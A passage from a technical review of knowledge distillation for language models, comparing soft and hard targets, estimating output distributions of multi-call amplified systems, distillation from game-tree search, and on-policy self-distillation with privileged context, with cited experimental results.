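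Khanbayov and Kurban found the same problem in a 1-billion-parameter Llama student trained on an 8-billion-parameter teacher's top 256 tokens. The teacher put 2.2% of its probability in the tail. Without a hard loss, the student put 7.8% there, compared with 4.7% for a student trained on the full vocabulary. Adding the hard loss lowered the top-256 student's share to 5.4%. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, students trained on the top 128 tokens with a hard loss had validation losses statistically indistinguishable from those of students trained on complete distributions.

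The harm from truncation varies. In the Llama experiment, students trained on full distributions predicted held-out text better than those trained on the top 256 tokens, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 11.65 against 12.15. But for two pairs of Qwen3 models, students trained on the top 1,024 tokens slightly outperformed those trained on full distributions. Truncation did much more harm when students trained on text they had written themselves. At positions where the teacher was uncertain about the next token, which are also where the full distribution can add the most, the KL divergence was 4.03 with the top 100 tokens and 0.59 with the full vocabulary.

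Random sampling avoids the bias. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025) draws, say, 50 tokens from the teacher's distribution and gives each draw a weight of 1/50. Unlikely tokens are usually missing from any one sample, but their weights are correct on average across samples. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) combines the top tokens with a random sample from the tail. In a small numerical test, the average gradient from this combination came within 0.2% of the exact one, while truncating and rescaling gave an error of 63%. A trainer with access to the teacher's weights can instead store the model's final internal state for each token and recompute the full distribution from it, which takes 8,192 bytes per token for Qwen3-8B. However, a more exact copy of the tail can also pass on harmful content or unintended traits.

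Training a direct-answer student often avoids the storage problem. If the answer to s^13(1) has to be one of eight digits, the trainer can keep all eight probabilities and ignore the rest of the vocabulary. With longer answers, token probabilities mix uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about wording. A teacher might split its probability among "7", "Seven" and "The answer" as openings, even if nearly all its answers would give the same number. A fixed answer format removes most of this variation.

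### Token distributions compared with sampled text

When a teacher writes an answer, it samples each token from its distribution. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (Wang, Kacuila and colleagues, 2026) points out that training on enough of this text leads to the same ideal student as training on the distributions themselves. Any difference in practice must come from limited data, limited capacity or the course of training.

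*Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (Lambert and Luccioni, 2026) compares students trained on text written by a 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2 teacher with students trained on the teacher's top 100 token probabilities. The second group's training gave equal weight to the hard and soft losses. Both groups used the same datasets of instructions, mathematics and code. Each score is the fraction of the teacher's benchmark results that the students kept, averaged over five benchmarks.

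| Student | Original dataset answers | Teacher's text | Teacher's token distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 7 billion | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| 13 billion | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

The distributions gave no advantage at any size, and the two methods used similar amounts of energy. This is only moderate evidence against soft targets. For the two larger students, both methods did much worse than training on the original answers, so the teacher's outputs may have been poor training material in this setup. Lambert and Luccioni also used the same training settings for every method instead of tuning them for each one, and truncation may have made the soft targets less effective.

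Wang and colleagues found that neither sampled tokens nor full distributions were the best target alone. Across seven pairs of models, a simple mixture of the two produced better students than distributions alone. Students trained on the mixture matched the teacher less closely on text the teacher had written, but more closely on their own text, which is what they continue from in use.

They explain this by dividing the positions in a text into two kinds. At some, the next token has to be exact. If a student writes "−" instead of "+" in a calculation, everything after it may be wrong, so even a small probability on the wrong sign is harmful. Hard targets help here by concentrating probability on one token. At other positions, several tokens, such as "great" and "excellent", would do equally well, and soft targets preserve that variety. Their mathematical argument bounds the extra error when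 the student is used, but doesn't show that the real error follows the bound.

This advantage of hard targets should matter less for a student that answers in one word, because no later text depends on that word. Its gain from soft targets depends mainly on how uncertain the system is about the answer, which the repeated runs used to measure the ceiling on agreement would also show. If the system's answers rarely vary, the budget is probably better spent on final answers to more questions. If they often vary, soft targets are worth testing on the questions where they do, provided the variation reflects uncertainty and not just different wording.

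## Getting a distribution out of a system made of many calls

Unlike a single network, an amplified system makes many calls to produce one answer. Most of these calls sample their output at random, so another run may produce a different answer. The system still has a distribution over answers, but it isn't directly visible.

*Language Model Cascades* (2022) treats a chain of model calls as a probabilistic program, in which each call draws a piece of text at random. The program then defines a joint distribution over the question, the intermediate text and the answer. Let x be the question, t everything in the transcript before the last call, and a an answer. The system's distribution is

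p(a | x) = Σₜ P(t | x) × p(a | x, t).

The system's distribution is the last call's distribution, averaged over all the transcripts that could have led to that call. There are too many transcripts to add up, so the trainer has to estimate the average.

### Counting answers or keeping probabilities

The obvious method is to run the whole system repeatedly and count how often each answer appears. If the last call's probabilities are available, the trainer can record those instead, either from one run or averaged over several.

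Suppose that the last call gives answer A a probability of 0.9 after 70% of transcripts and 0.2 after the other 30%. The true probability of A is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

| Method | What one run contributes | Variance per run | Runs needed for a standard error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count answers | 1 if the answer is A, otherwise 0 | 0.214 | 86 |
| Average the last call's probabilities | 0.9 or 0.2 | 0.103 | 42 |

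Both methods are right on average, but keeping the probabilities roughly halves the number of runs. To see why, write q for the last call's probability of A, which varies from transcript to transcript, and p for its average. Then

p(1 − p) = average of q(1 − q) + variance of q,

or 0.214 = 0.111 + 0.103 in the example. The first term on the right comes from the last call's random draw, and the second from differences between transcripts. Recording q removes the first term and leaves the second.

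If the last call is certain of its answer once it has the subanswers, it adds no randomness, and the trainer might as well count answers. For example, the last step for s^13(1) is a lookup. Given that 12 steps lead to 3, the answer is 7 with probability 1, so any uncertainty arose earlier. The same is likely true when the last call writes out its reasoning before answering, because the reasoning usually determines the answer. If instead every run produces the same subanswers, a single run gives the exact distribution.

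Some model providers don't reveal probabilities. In that case, the trainer can sample the last answer several times from each transcript, which takes fewer calls than rerunning the whole system. In a tree of seven calls with the probabilities above, sampling the last answer three times raises the number of calls per transcript from seven to nine. But fewer transcripts are needed for the same precision, so the total number of calls falls by about 16%.

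The trainer has to average the probabilities themselves, because averaging their logarithms and rescaling would give A about 0.75 in the example instead of 0.69. The recorded probabilities also have to be the ones the system samples from. If B were the only other possible answer, a system that always took the last call's most probable answer would return A on 70% of runs rather than 69%.

For short answers from a fixed list, the trainer may not need to sample. When the 2018 system splits s^13(1) once, the student gives a distribution over eight numbers for s^6(1). The trainer can then ask for s^6(y) for each of the eight possible values of y, weight each result by the probability of that y, and apply the final lookup. This takes nine student evaluations and gives the system's exact distribution, provided the calls are independent and the splitting rule is fixed. Subanswers written as free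 text have no such list, so the trainer has to sample them.

### Whether to run the same question again

One run gives a poor estimate for any particular question, since in the example it gives 0.9 or 0.2, never 0.69. It can still be a good training target. The soft loss is linear in the teacher's probabilities, apart from a term that doesn't depend on the student, so training on several runs separately has the same effect as training on their average. Errors in single runs can also cancel out across similar questions.

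Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, analysed the effect of averaging several of a teacher's responses to the same question. In linear regression, if the teacher's responses have variance σ² around its true output, the average of k responses has variance σ²/k. The variance of the student's fitted weights and the disagreement between students trained on different samples also fall in proportion to 1/k.

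That result holds the number of questions fixed, but on a fixed budget, running each question more times means asking fewer questions. With 1,000 runs, a trainer could ask 1,000 questions once or 200 questions five times. The second plan gives each target a fifth of the variance but provides a fifth as many targets, and in linear regression the two effects cancel. The first plan is usually better because it covers a wider range of questions. Repeating questions makes sense when questions are scarce, or when the trainer needs an accurate distribution for each test question to measure fidelity. A large network might gain more from repeats than linear regression does, because it can memorise a single noisy target.

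Cui and Pei also tested language models, using GPT-2 as the teacher and the smaller DistilGPT2 as the student on biomedical questions. Students trained on one sampled response per question had noticeably narrower distributions than the teacher. Training on more responses gave these results:

| Responses per question | Similarity to the correct answer | Variance between students | Match with the teacher's variability (R²) |
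|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.319 | 0.015 | 0.071 |
| 3 | 0.346 | 0.016 | 0.109 |
| 5 | 0.353 | 0.017 | 0.138 |

The last column shows how well the spread of the teacher's answers to a question predicts the spread of the student's. This score improved with more responses, but a student fine-tuned on correct answers, with no teacher, got 0.151. The best method Cui and Pei tried with five responses reached 0.152, so these students matched the teacher's pattern of uncertainty no better than one trained without the teacher's outputs. The variance between students didn't fall as it does in linear regression, and students with more responses also had more text to learn from for each question. The gain in answer quality is real but modest, and both models are small and old.

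Their other proposal, variance-weighting, mixes the teacher's average response with the student's own, giving more weight to whichever varies less. This minimises the variance of the target but does not account for bias. A student that gives the same wrong answer every time has low variance, so the method would pull the target towards that answer. This is a serious drawback with an amplified teacher, because the student is most likely to be consistently wrong on the hard questions that the system was built to answer.

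### The chosen move or the whole search

No study has compared these ways of estimating the distribution for a system that splits questions into parts. The best evidence on what a fast model should copy from a slow, composite teacher comes from board games, where the teacher is a tree search guided by a network or by simulated games.

Monte Carlo tree search, the usual method, explores many continuations from a position and spends more of its simulations on moves that have led to good results. It then plays the move it has visited most. The visit counts also form a distribution over moves, which the search produces without extra work.

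Anthony and colleagues compared two targets in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Their search ran 10,000 simulations per position. One network learned only the most visited move, a*, and the other learned the share of visits that each move received:

- Chosen-move loss = −log π(a*)
- Visit-count loss = −Σₐ (visits to a / 10,000) × log π(a)

Here π(a) is the probability that the network gives to move a. After training on 100,000 positions, the two networks were about equally good at predicting the search's choice. The chosen-move network was wrong on 47.0% of positions and the visit-count network on 47.7%. But the visit-count network was the stronger player by 50 ± 13 points on Elo, the standard scale of playing strength, which corresponds to an expected score of about 57%.

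Anthony and colleagues explain the gain by how the two losses penalise mistakes. Suppose the search visits one move 5,000 times, a second 4,800 times and a third hardly at all. The chosen-move loss penalises the second and third moves equally, whereas the visit-count loss penalises the second much less. The network can then use its limited capacity on positions where the choice matters. The result also shows a weakness of top-answer agreement as a measure of fidelity, since the network that agreed with the teacher slightly less often had learned more of what made the teacher good.

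This is only one comparison in one game, but it is well controlled because both targets came from the same searches. With three more batches of 100,000 positions, now drawn from the student's own play, the visit-count network gained another 120 Elo points and won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from. Anthony and colleagues also preferred visit counts because the network would guide later searches and so needed sensible estimates for moves that the current search had rejected. A student in iterated amplification plays a similar role when it answers subquestions for the next teacher.

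AlphaZero uses the same kind of target. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained one network to predict both the search's move distribution and the result of the game. Leaving out a term that keeps the weights small, the loss is

(z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ,

where z is the result (−1, 0 or 1), v is the network's prediction of it, πₐ is the search's probability for move a and pₐ is the network's. Within 24 hours of starting from random play, the program was playing chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level. This shows that visit counts are good enough to drive the whole loop. It doesn't show that they are better than chosen moves, which Silver and colleagues didn't test as an alternative.

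### Best moves, position values and move values

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) tried to distil Stockfish 16, one of the strongest chess engines, into networks that don't search. It compared three targets: the best move, Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning from the current position, and the same estimate for each legal move.

These are the results for students with 9 million parameters. The Elo figures are relative to the best-move student in each comparison.

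| Target | Puzzles solved, same games | Elo, same games | Elo, same number of training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best move | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |
| Position value | 77.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Value of every move | 83.3% | +492 | +252 |

When Ruoss and colleagues trained students on the same million games, the one trained on every move's value was by far the strongest. But a position has about 30 legal moves, so this student had about 1.6 billion training pairs, while the others had about 55 million. When each student was given 40 million pairs, it lost its advantage over the student trained on position values. Both were still about 250 points stronger than the student trained on best moves.

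Counting pairs is also unfair to move values because they take fewer evaluations to produce. To label the best move, Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish evaluate every legal move and kept only the winner. Forty million best-move labels therefore took over a billion evaluations, compared with 40 million for the same number of move values. If running the teacher takes most of the compute, discarding the other values is wasteful, much like discarding the subanswers in a transcript.

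Some of the 250-point gap, however, could come from how the students choose moves. The best-move student evaluates the position once and plays its top choice, whereas the other two do a shallow search, evaluating every legal move, or the position after it, before choosing. The network in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) scored 2374 Elo when it chose a move in one evaluation and 2466 when it compared the values of all legal moves, which took about 20 times as much computation. An older network gained 72 points in the same way. If Ruoss and colleagues' student models benefited about as much, most of the gap would remain.

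Ruoss and colleagues suspect that the rest comes from lost information. They expect that a student trained on the teacher's full distribution over moves would largely catch up with the value-trained students, but they didn't test this. The closest thing to a test is Chessformer, which Monroe and colleagues trained on visit counts from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Chessformer reached 2374 with one evaluation per move, while the largest student trained on move values, which evaluates every legal move, reached 2299. The two differ in teacher, training data and architecture as well as in target. Architecture may matter most, since an older Leela network of almost the same size as Chessformer scored only 2096. So a model can learn strong play from a distribution and use it in a single pass, but the choice of target may not explain Chessformer's higher score.

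None of these students fully replaced its teacher. The largest student model that Ruoss and colleagues trained, with 270 million parameters, was about 400 Elo points below the version of Stockfish that labelled its data.

### What visit counts leave out

Later work has found two problems with visit counts. The first appears when the search is short. With 16 simulations and 30 legal moves, at least 14 moves get no visits, whether they are good or bad. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) describes how Gumbel AlphaZero, a version designed for small numbers of simulations, drops visit counts as training targets. It uses the estimated values of the moves the search has tried and the network's own estimates for the rest. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) gives the rule:

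new probability of a ∝ old probability of a × exp(c × value of a),

where c grows with the number of visits to the most visited move. The variance of an average value falls as one over the number of visits, so the rule trusts the values more as evidence accumulates. If two moves start level and their values differ by 0.1, the better one gets 73% when c is 10 and over 99% when c is 50.

*Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) points out that filling in values for moves the search never examined can give those moves a lot of probability, which is dangerous in games where one bad move loses. It therefore uses the full distribution as the search's improved policy but plays only moves the search has visited.

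The second problem is that the best move for a player that searches may not be the best for one that doesn't. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, call visit counts "only a noisy proxy" for the best move when the network must play on without searching. They trained the released Chessformer network further on games against itself, which raised its accuracy on puzzles from 93.9% to at most 94.9% and its strength by at most about 17 Elo points. The small gain suggests that the network had already learned, by imitating visit counts, most of what it could learn from this kind of self-play.

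They also found that when the original network failed a puzzle, its second choice was correct 71% of the time. Further training could move such solutions into first place, but it recovered none to which the network had given a probability below about 5%. A student trained on a full distribution may therefore be easier to improve later, although Miłosz and colleagues didn't compare it with one trained only on best moves. In a separate control, training on puzzles alone raised puzzle accuracy to 96.8% but lowered the network's rating by 258 Elo points. Someone distilling an amplified system could make the same mistake by training and testing only on its hardest questions.

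### How far the comparison with search goes

Question-splitting, like tree search, improves on a fast model by calling it many times, but their distributions mean different things. Visit counts in a search mostly reflect how good each move looked. A search that splits its visits 52 to 46 between two moves may well choose the same move every time, and the split shows that the other looked nearly as good. A question-splitting system that answers A on 52% of runs and B on 46% is inconsistent. Both answers may be good, or every B may come from a common misreading of one subquestion.

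The 50-point gain in Hex depended on the counts showing which mistakes were less serious. Answer frequencies carry that information only if the system's more frequent errors are also its less serious ones. A trainer could get something closer to move values by having the system score several candidate answers to each question, but those scores would be the system's own estimates. AlphaZero's search also relies on its network's own estimates of positions, but the network trains on the results of finished games, which the rules settle, so bad estimates are eventually tested against real results. A transit plan has no equivalent check, and repeating the run won't reveal an error that the system makes every time.

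A chess program can list every legal move and give each a probability, but there is no limit to the number of possible written answers. Before counting how often each answer comes up, someone has to decide which ones mean the same thing. That decision can change the distribution more than running the system another ten times would.

Repeated runs also take time and compute. Anthony and colleagues' search ran its 10,000 simulations in 0.3 seconds, whereas an amplified system may need many model calls for one answer. With only ten runs, there is a 60% chance that an answer whose true probability is 5% never appears. For most training questions, it is reasonable to run the system once and keep the last call's probabilities where they are available. The repeated runs that measure the ceiling on agreement would also show how much the transcripts vary. Reading the runs that disagree would show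 whether the alternatives are good answers or recurring mistakes.

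## Letting a teacher that sees the transcript score the student's own attempts

A student that trains on recorded text learns to continue the teacher's writing, but in use it has to continue its own. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Suppose a student writes out its working for s^13(1) and begins "Thirteen is twice six plus one. Six steps from 1 lead to 3." The correct number is 4. No correct transcript contains this mistake, so the student was never trained on what should come next. Longer answers are more likely to contain something the teacher would never write. If each token has a 1% chance of being such a token, only about 13% of 200-token answers will contain none.

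On-policy distillation removes the mismatch by training the student on its own text. One round works as follows:

1. The student reads a question and writes an attempt, sampling each token from its own distribution.
2. The teacher reads the question and the attempt. At each position, it computes the probability it would give to every possible next token. It writes nothing, so a single pass covers the whole attempt.
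3. The trainer measures the divergence between the teacher's and the student's distributions at each position and averages it over the attempt.
4. The trainer adjusts the student's weights to reduce this average, and the updated student writes new attempts.

### Forward and reverse KL

KL divergence isn't symmetric, so the trainer has to choose a direction. The teacher assigns token j probability pⱼ, and the student assigns it qⱼ.

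- Forward KL = Σⱼ pⱼ log(pⱼ/qⱼ), the form used so far. This is large when the student gives almost no probability to something the teacher might write.
- Reverse KL = Σⱼ qⱼ log(qⱼ/pⱼ). This is large when the student writes things the teacher almost never would.

The choice matters most when the student can't match the teacher exactly. Suppose there are two good ways to continue a sentence and one bad one, and the teacher gives them 49.5%, 49.5% and 1%. Two imperfect students compare as follows:

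| Student | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| One-third on each continuation | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| 98% on one good continuation, 1% on each of the others | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL is lower for the student that covers both good continuations, even though it writes the bad one a third of the time, while reverse KL is lower for the student that nearly always writes one good continuation but no longer writes the other.

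*On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 blog post from the AI company Thinking Machines, uses a form of reverse KL that needs only one number from the teacher per token. The penalty on each token the student wrote is log q − log p, where q is the student's probability for that token and p is the teacher's. In one example, a student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic, overlooking that they melt. The penalty fell on the words that began this line of reasoning. The wrong final answer received almost no penalty because it followed predictably from the text before it. The teacher's probabilities therefore measure how likely each word is given the preceding words, not whether the answer is right.

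### Reported savings

*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) introduced generalized knowledge distillation, the general form of this method. It allows either direction of KL divergence and any mixture of fixed and student-written text. In one experiment on the GSM8K mathematics problems, the teacher and student were the same size. The teacher had trained on the benchmark and scored 20.5%, while the student started at 14.4%. After distillation, the student outscored its teacher, and training on the student's own text worked better than training on fixed text.

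Thinking Machines quotes later results on much stronger models, from the technical report on Qwen3, a family of open models. A student already trained on teacher-written text scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded whole attempts for reaching the right answer, raised this to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours. On-policy distillation raised the same student's score from 55.0% to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU-hours.

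In its own experiment, Thinking Machines started with an 8-billion-parameter student that scored 60% on AIME after training on 400,000 recorded answers. On-policy distillation raised the score to 70% with about 77,000 more prompts. The company extrapolated from the earlier training and estimated that reaching 70% with recorded answers would have taken about 2 million prompts. By that estimate, on-policy distillation uses about 9 times less compute if the recorded answers already exist and 30 times less if someone has to generate them. Both figures depend on the extrapolation, and the 10-point gain is only three AIME problems.

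These savings require a teacher that can score a whole attempt in one pass. An amplified system can't do this, because no single network in it assigns a probability to each word of the student's attempt.

### Putting the transcript in the teacher's context

One solution is to run the slow system once, put its transcript in the context of an ordinary model, and let that model do the scoring. The student sees only the question. With x for the question, c for the extra context and y for the student's attempt, the loss is

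(1/|y|) Σₙ KL( p(· | x, c, y₁…yₙ₋₁) ‖ q(· | x, y₁…yₙ₋₁) ).

The teacher is usually a copy of the student, frozen at its starting weights, in which case researchers call the method on-policy self-distillation. The method combines rationales with soft targets, because the reasoning in the transcript shapes the probabilities the student learns from, but the student never has to write that reasoning. The same transcript can be used to score every attempt at a question, so the trainer runs the slow system only once per question.

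*One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) traces the idea to a 2009 theory by Vapnik and Vashist called learning using privileged information, meaning information available in training but not in use. Most of the recent experiments train on competition mathematics and use a worked solution as the privileged context. Robert and Qader report that in the method's first paper, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on AIME 2025 rose from 36.7% to 43.9% within 50 training steps but slipped to 41.1% by the end. The method used one attempt of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while reinforcement learning used eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens each.

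They also warn that such gains are hard to trust on small benchmarks. On 30 problems, two sets of samples from the same model can differ by as much as 15 points, and Qwen models sometimes improve even when the training signal is random.

Much of this method is unnecessary for a student that answers in one word. Its answer to s^13(1) is a single token, so there is no earlier text in which it could have gone wrong. The loss reduces to the divergence between the student's distribution over answers and the teacher's after it reads the transcript. If the same model made the system's last call from the same material, the teacher's distribution is the one from that call, used as a soft target. For a transcript that ends in 7, it will be close to a hard label. Scoring the student's own attempts can help when the answer runs to several sentences, as a transit plan would, or when the student may write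 a little working first.

### Does the solution itself help?

It seems obvious that a student learns from what is in the solution. Several 2026 experiments tested this by taking the solution away.

In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher a worked solution to a different problem and told it that the example was neither a solution nor a hint. The table shows the percentage accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student, averaged over three competitions.

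| What the teacher read besides the problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 18.7 |
| Solution to the same problem | 23.1 |
| Solutions to other mathematics problems | 26.1 |
| The same algebra solution every time | 28.5 |
| That solution with an error that changes its answer | 29.6 |
| Solutions to physics problems | 15.9 |
| A solution to 1 + 1 | 4.3 |
| The correct answer without a solution | 15.3 |
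| Nothing | 0.8 |

Ichihara and colleagues conclude that much of the gain comes from how a substantial mathematical example changes the teacher's behaviour, not from the answer it contains. The 8-billion-parameter student showed the same pattern more strongly, averaging 31.1% with solutions to the same problems and 41.4% with solutions to different ones.

The table is hard to interpret because the student's accuracy fell below 1% when the teacher had nothing extra to read. In that case the teacher had the same starting weights and the same problem as the student, so if their inputs had been identical, the loss would have started at zero and the student wouldn't have changed. A difference in prompt wording or a fault in the training setup could explain the drop, and either might have affected other rows too. Each row also comes from a single training run.

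Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, used a more careful control. For each of 5,319 problems, they wrote six kinds of context that all gave the same answer, ranging from the bare answer (13 tokens on average) to a full reasoning trace (about 4,900). Their models can reply directly or use a thinking mode, in which they reason in writing first. The teacher used the prompt format for thinking mode, the student wrote its training attempts without thinking, and the tests allowed thinking. The teacher and student therefore differed even when the teacher had no extra context.

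After 100 training steps, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student improved by 1.8 points with no extra context, 2.4 with the bare answer, 2.4 with the full trace and 3.1 with a polished solution. The polished solution's 1.3-point advantage over no context was no longer statistically significant after correction for six comparisons. In a second model, SmolLM3-3B, the full trace added 2.0 points over no context at step 50, but by step 100 all three versions Zhang and colleagues tried had fallen below the untrained model.

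The content of the solution still mattered somewhat. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the polished solution with one of the same length from another problem, accuracy fell by about 2 points in a single run. Ichihara and colleagues got better results from other problems' solutions, but the two findings may be compatible because Ichihara's prompt labelled the example as unrelated. Without that label, a teacher could treat the unrelated solution as the right one and push the student towards it.

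### A teacher that can solve the problem but not mark the attempt

In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) looked for where the solution's value gets lost, using Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

The teachers were able to use the solutions. The 4-billion-parameter model had failed all 12 of its attempts at each of 44 problems. When it tried these problems again, it was right 1% of the time without the solution and 64% of the time with it. When the same model had to continue from a student's mistake, the solution raised its success rate from 66% to 88.5%.

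They were much worse at spotting mistakes. When asked whether a partial attempt was correct so far, teachers with the solution flagged only 13% to 25.5% of the faulty ones. Token probabilities were not reliable either. The divergence from the teacher should be larger on incorrect attempts if it is a useful sign of error, but in most settings it separated them from correct ones little better than chance. Evidently, a teacher can solve a problem by following the solution and still fail to find the mistake in someone else's attempt.

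The training results fit this. When the teacher used thinking mode and the student trained and was tested without it, students scored higher if their teacher saw only the problem than if it also saw the solution. After 100 steps, the difference was 15.2 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 8.6 for the largest. For the smallest it was 1.4, which could be chance. Qiu and Agarwal call this "reasoning arbitrage" because the gain comes from the difference between the thinking and non-thinking modes.

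These students weren't answering at once, so the result doesn't show a slow process teaching a fast one. Turning thinking mode off doesn't stop a model from reasoning step by step in its visible reply. When Zhang and colleagues tested their Qwen students with thinking mode off, training with no extra context beat training with full traces by 10.8 points. But the better students also wrote longer replies, and the order reversed when only the first 4,000 tokens counted. At least part of the gain therefore probably came from writing more reasoning in the visible reply.

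Qiu and Agarwal's results on their hardest questions better show whether a student can do without the reasoning. For each model, they collected problems it had failed in all 16 attempts without thinking, then trained it on them for about 16 passes. Accuracy on these problems reached only 3% to 7% without thinking, while the same trained models scored 62% to 78% with thinking. The sets were small, so training took only 6 to 30 weight updates, and longer training might work better.

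### How much of the solution to show

If the teacher does get a solution, the trainer can choose how much of it to reveal. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the full solution with its bare answer and with three kinds of short hint, which named a strategy, described the problem without committing to a method, or gave only the problem's category. The hints averaged 18 to 39 tokens, against 657 for a full solution, and were not supposed to reveal the answer. The accuracy figures are percentages averaged over three competitions.

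| Teacher's context | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 35.9 | 60.3 | 62.1 |
| Full solution | 43.9 | 63.4 | 66.7 |
| Named strategy | 40.8 | 64.1 | 68.2 |
| Description of the problem | 42.8 | 64.8 | 66.9 |
| Problem category | 43.6 | 64.6 | 67.2 |
| Answer only | 42.1 | 63.6 | 66.8 |

Full solutions worked best for the smallest student, and hints worked better for the other two. Tian and colleagues suggest that a full solution may tie the teacher to one derivation, whereas a hint lets it judge the student's approach. A small model may need the full solution because it can't reconstruct the derivation from a hint. The table reports the best score from eight checkpoints on each competition, which inflates the results. When scores are averaged over all checkpoints and three training runs, the problem description and category still beat the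 full solution by about 1 point for the 4-billion-parameter student and about half a point for the 8-billion-parameter student.

Giving the teacher full solutions as context moved its probabilities furthest from the student's at every size, but gave the best average only at the smallest. So a trainer can't find the most useful context by picking the one that shifts the teacher's probabilities most.

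In *Is More Privileged Information Better?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried a context closer to a decomposition. A separate model rewrote each solution as a starting state, a goal, a list of constraints and an ordered path of steps. Each step gave an operation, the conditions for using it and the resulting state. The 4-billion-parameter student scored 64.3% with this guidance, compared with 61.7% with full solutions and 61.8% before training. It scored 61.8% with guidance from another problem and 62.2% when the logical order of the steps was broken.

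The apparent advantage depends on how Zhao and colleagues chose checkpoints. For these figures, each method could use a different checkpoint for each competition. When they compared each method's single best checkpoint, structured guidance trailed full solutions by 0.7 points at 1.7 billion parameters, tied at 4 billion and led by 0.7 at 8 billion. The evidence that structure improves accuracy is therefore weak.

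Structured guidance did make students less likely to mention a reference solution, answer key or hint that wasn't in their prompt. They did so in 2.2% of replies on new problems after learning from full solutions, and in 0.4% after learning with structured guidance.

### The imitation gap

A student that cites a solution it can't see has copied behaviour that made sense only for its teacher. This is an example of a more general problem, often called the imitation gap, where the best action for an agent with extra information can be a bad one for an agent without it.

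Suppose that each of two methods works on half of all problems, and that a short check shows which one applies. A teacher with the solution in its context gives 95% probability to starting the method that works, 1% to starting the other and 4% to making the check. The student can't tell the two kinds of problem apart, so forward KL trains it toward the average of the teacher's distributions, which is 48% for each method and 4% for the check. It then uses the right method about 52% of the time, whereas always checking first would make it right every time. Reverse KL leads to a rescaled geometric mean instead, which raises the probability of checking to 17%. In both cases, the student mostly learns to commit to a guess, because the teacher already has the solution and so gives the check little probability.

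One-word answers suffer less from this, because they leave no room for checking. If two questions look the same to the student and the teacher is certain of 7 for one and 3 for the other, forward KL teaches the student to give each answer a probability of one half, which is the right level of confidence. Forward KL also recovers the slow system's distribution. In the earlier example, where the last call's probability for answer A depended on the transcript, forward KL gives the student the correct average of 0.69, while reverse KL gives about 0.75.

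The gap is more dangerous for models that reason at length, because much of their accuracy comes from checking their work and changing course. Robert and Qader cite losses of up to 17% on such models. Qiu and Agarwal found that 100 steps of ordinary self-distillation lowered the models' scores by 1.9 to 3.6 points when thinking mode was on for the teacher, the student's attempts and the tests. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, switching the student from short direct attempts to long reasoning ones turned gains into losses, even with the same teacher and solutions. However, the training loss covered only the first 1,024 tokens of each attempt, so a smaller share of the long attempts was scored.

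It is less certain that lost checking causes the damage. Qiu and Agarwal cite one study in which richer teacher context suppressed expressions of uncertainty and another in which it penalised words that signal reconsideration. Zhang and colleagues also found that every kind of context lowered the probability of words such as "wait", "but" and "check", but this happened both in the setup that helped and in the one that hurt. When they stopped penalising those words, the student used them about as often as before and was no more accurate.

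### Proposed remedies

The best-supported remedy is Purified OPSD. It discounts the part of the teacher's signal that comes from the solution alone and keeps the target close to what the original model would write after reading only the problem. In the setting where Qiu and Agarwal saw ordinary self-distillation lower accuracy, the purified version finished 0.7 to 1.9 points above the untrained models. On two coding benchmarks it beat the ordinary version by 4.5 and 6.6 points. These gains are also the clearest evidence that solutions can add something useful, since a teacher that saw only the problem would have produced no training signal here. Building each target takes three passes through frozen models.

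Another approach is to give the teacher reasoning that the student could have produced. In *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Tan and Hong (2026) had the student attempt each problem several times. The teacher then read the shortest correct attempt while scoring the start of the longest wrong one. They added the loss from this scoring to ordinary reinforcement learning with a weight proportional to 4r(1 − r), where r is the share of attempts that were correct. The weight is largest when half the attempts succeed and zero when all or none do. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 65.6%, compared with 64.8% when the teacher read a reference solution and 64.0% with reinforcement learning alone. For smaller models the reference solution still worked better, perhaps because their correct attempts were less reliable.

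Tan and Hong's method needs a way to tell which attempts are correct. With an amplified system, the trainer could instead check whether each attempt agrees with the system's final answer. A transcript might also narrow the imitation gap without any special method. In iterated amplification, copies of the student write the subanswers by working on easier questions, so the student could have produced nearly all of the transcript one piece at a time, though perhaps not in one pass.

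### Criticism as the context

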